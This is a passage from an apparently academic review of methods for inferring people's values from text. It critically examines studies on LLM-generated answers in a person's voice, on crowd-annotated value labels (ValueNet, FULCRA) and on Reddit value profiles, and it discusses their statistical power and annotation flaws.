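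Yun and colleagues also had a model answer personal questions in each participant's voice, such as "What does love mean to you?" Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, answers based only on their nineteen questionnaire scores averaged 4.62, and answers based on random values averaged 3.70. Nineteen scores are apparently enough to produce answers that people recognise as their own, so an accurate profile would be useful but also easy to misuse. Of the 20 participants, 17 worried about companies making such profiles.

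### Do people who hold a value agree with texts labelled with it?

A more basic objection is that even perfect agreement between annotators wouldn't make their labels informative about speakers. Annotators record which value a text seems to express, and they may have the wrong idea of what people with that value say. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 items from ValueNet and 20 from FULCRA, the set of chatbot replies that GPT-4 had labelled.

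Forty people responded to each item and completed a questionnaire about their values. For ValueNet, they said whether they would do or say what the item described. For FULCRA, they rated how likely they were to answer as the chatbot did. If a label such as "benevolence" is informative about speakers, people who value benevolence more should be more likely to say yes.

Items seldom correlated with the value on their label. Nine of the ValueNet items clearly correlated with at least one value, but only one correlated with the value it was labeled with. For FULCRA, 11 items clearly correlated with at least one value, and two matched their label. Han and colleagues conclude that the remaining labels probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes.

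The result suggests that the links between these labels and people's values are weak, which is a concern for building profiles from the labels, but it doesn't show that the links don't exist. With 40 people, the test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time. If every label had a true correlation of 0.3 with its value, nine or ten of the 20 items should have passed. If the true correlation were 0.1, only about two would have. The observed counts of one and two are closer to the second case.

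The other correlations don't show that the items express different values, either. Han and colleagues compared each item with ten values. If the items were unrelated to anyone's values and the ten tests were independent, about eight of the 20 items would still have at least one correlation that passed the usual 5 per cent test. The actual counts, 9 and 11, are barely higher.

The questions also changed what the labels were about. ValueNet's label describes whether an action serves or harms a value, and a person can hold the value without wanting to do the action. One item, "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime", had the label "universalism" but appealed less to people who valued universalism. Han and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent annotation. But in nearly half of ValueNet's items, the action is labeled as harming the value, and Han and colleagues don't say whether they took that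 into account. If the workers had marked the purchase as harming universalism, the negative correlation would be consistent with the label.

Han and colleagues propose choosing labels by correlation instead. They had about 46 people rate each of 520 replies to questions, and gave a reply a value label if agreement with it had a correlation with that value above 0.3 or below -0.3. Psychologists choose questionnaire items in a similar way, so the idea is sound, but the samples are again too small. Of the 5,200 possible correlations between the 520 replies and ten values, 549 passed this threshold, while chance alone would produce roughly 220.

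Some of the resulting labels are hard to believe. One reply advises a lonely person to contact family, old friends or colleagues. Agreement with it correlated at 0.49 with valuing achievement and at −0.34 with valuing benevolence. This pattern could be real, but among 5,200 correlations it could also be due to chance. Repeating the ratings with a few hundred new people would show which.

Even if convincing, this objection would apply only to held values. An argument for a curfew appeals to security whether or not people who care about security support curfews. Han and colleagues' findings therefore pose no problem for a researcher identifying which values a newspaper appeals to, but someone inferring what Jerry cares about has to take them into account.

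### Whether more messages solve the problem

The best reply on behalf of profiles is that they combine many utterances. A single answer to a questionnaire is also a poor measure of a value, which is why psychologists average several. Suppose each utterance has a correlation of *r* with a held value, and any two utterances by the same person have a correlation of *c*. The average of *k* utterances then correlates with the held value at

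*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*))

If *r* is only 0.1 and the held value is the only thing that a person's utterances have in common, *c* is 0.01. Then 100 utterances, each very weak evidence on its own, would give a good profile, with a correlation of 0.71.

But a person's utterances usually share influences other than the value being measured. Someone who works in airport security will mention safety often, whatever they care about. If such influences raise *c* to 0.05, 100 utterances give a correlation of only 0.41, and adding more can't raise it above 0.45. Utterances from different relationships and situations should help more. One participant in *Value Faces* similarly thought that the values that varied between her relationships showed how she treats different people, and that the stable ones described her.

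van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, had plenty of messages. They collected 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 Reddit users, or around 600 per user. A BERT classifier trained on ValueNet and on Kiesel and colleagues' arguments decided which of the ten values each comment mentioned. A user's profile was the share of mentions that went to each value.

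They then took pairs of users who had replied to each other about Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter or US party politics. Crowdworkers had already labelled whether each reply agreed or disagreed. If the profiles captured something important about people, users who disagreed should have had less similar profiles, on average, than users who agreed.

van der Meer and colleagues ran 100 tests, using five forums, four measures of similarity and five minimum numbers of value mentions per user. Most favoured the hypothesis of no difference. The exceptions all required at least ten value mentions per user, which fits the idea that profiles need enough data, and many came from the Black Lives Matter forum. In a second experiment, 26 people gave their own values by questionnaire and judged whether they agreed with comments, 572 judgements in all. Replacing one estimated profile in each pair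 with a questionnaire profile again linked values to disagreement only under some conditions.

The profiles may still be accurate despite the mostly negative result, because people with the same values can disagree about facts. Two users who both care about security may disagree about whether Brexit makes Britain safer.

The method also made a link harder to find. To train the classifier, van der Meer and colleagues merged ValueNet's "yes" and "no" answers into one "relevant" category. A user who keeps defending tradition and one who keeps attacking it could therefore end up with the same profile, even though one would expect them to disagree. Because the profiles use shares, each extra comment about security also lowers a user's score for the other nine values, as if not mentioning a value meant giving it low priority.

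The classifier may have misread Reddit comments as well. Stimulation was one of the two most common values in all five groups of users, though it is fairly rare in labelled arguments and news. Reddit users may talk about excitement and novelty that often, but nobody seems to have checked the classifier's labels on a sample of their comments.
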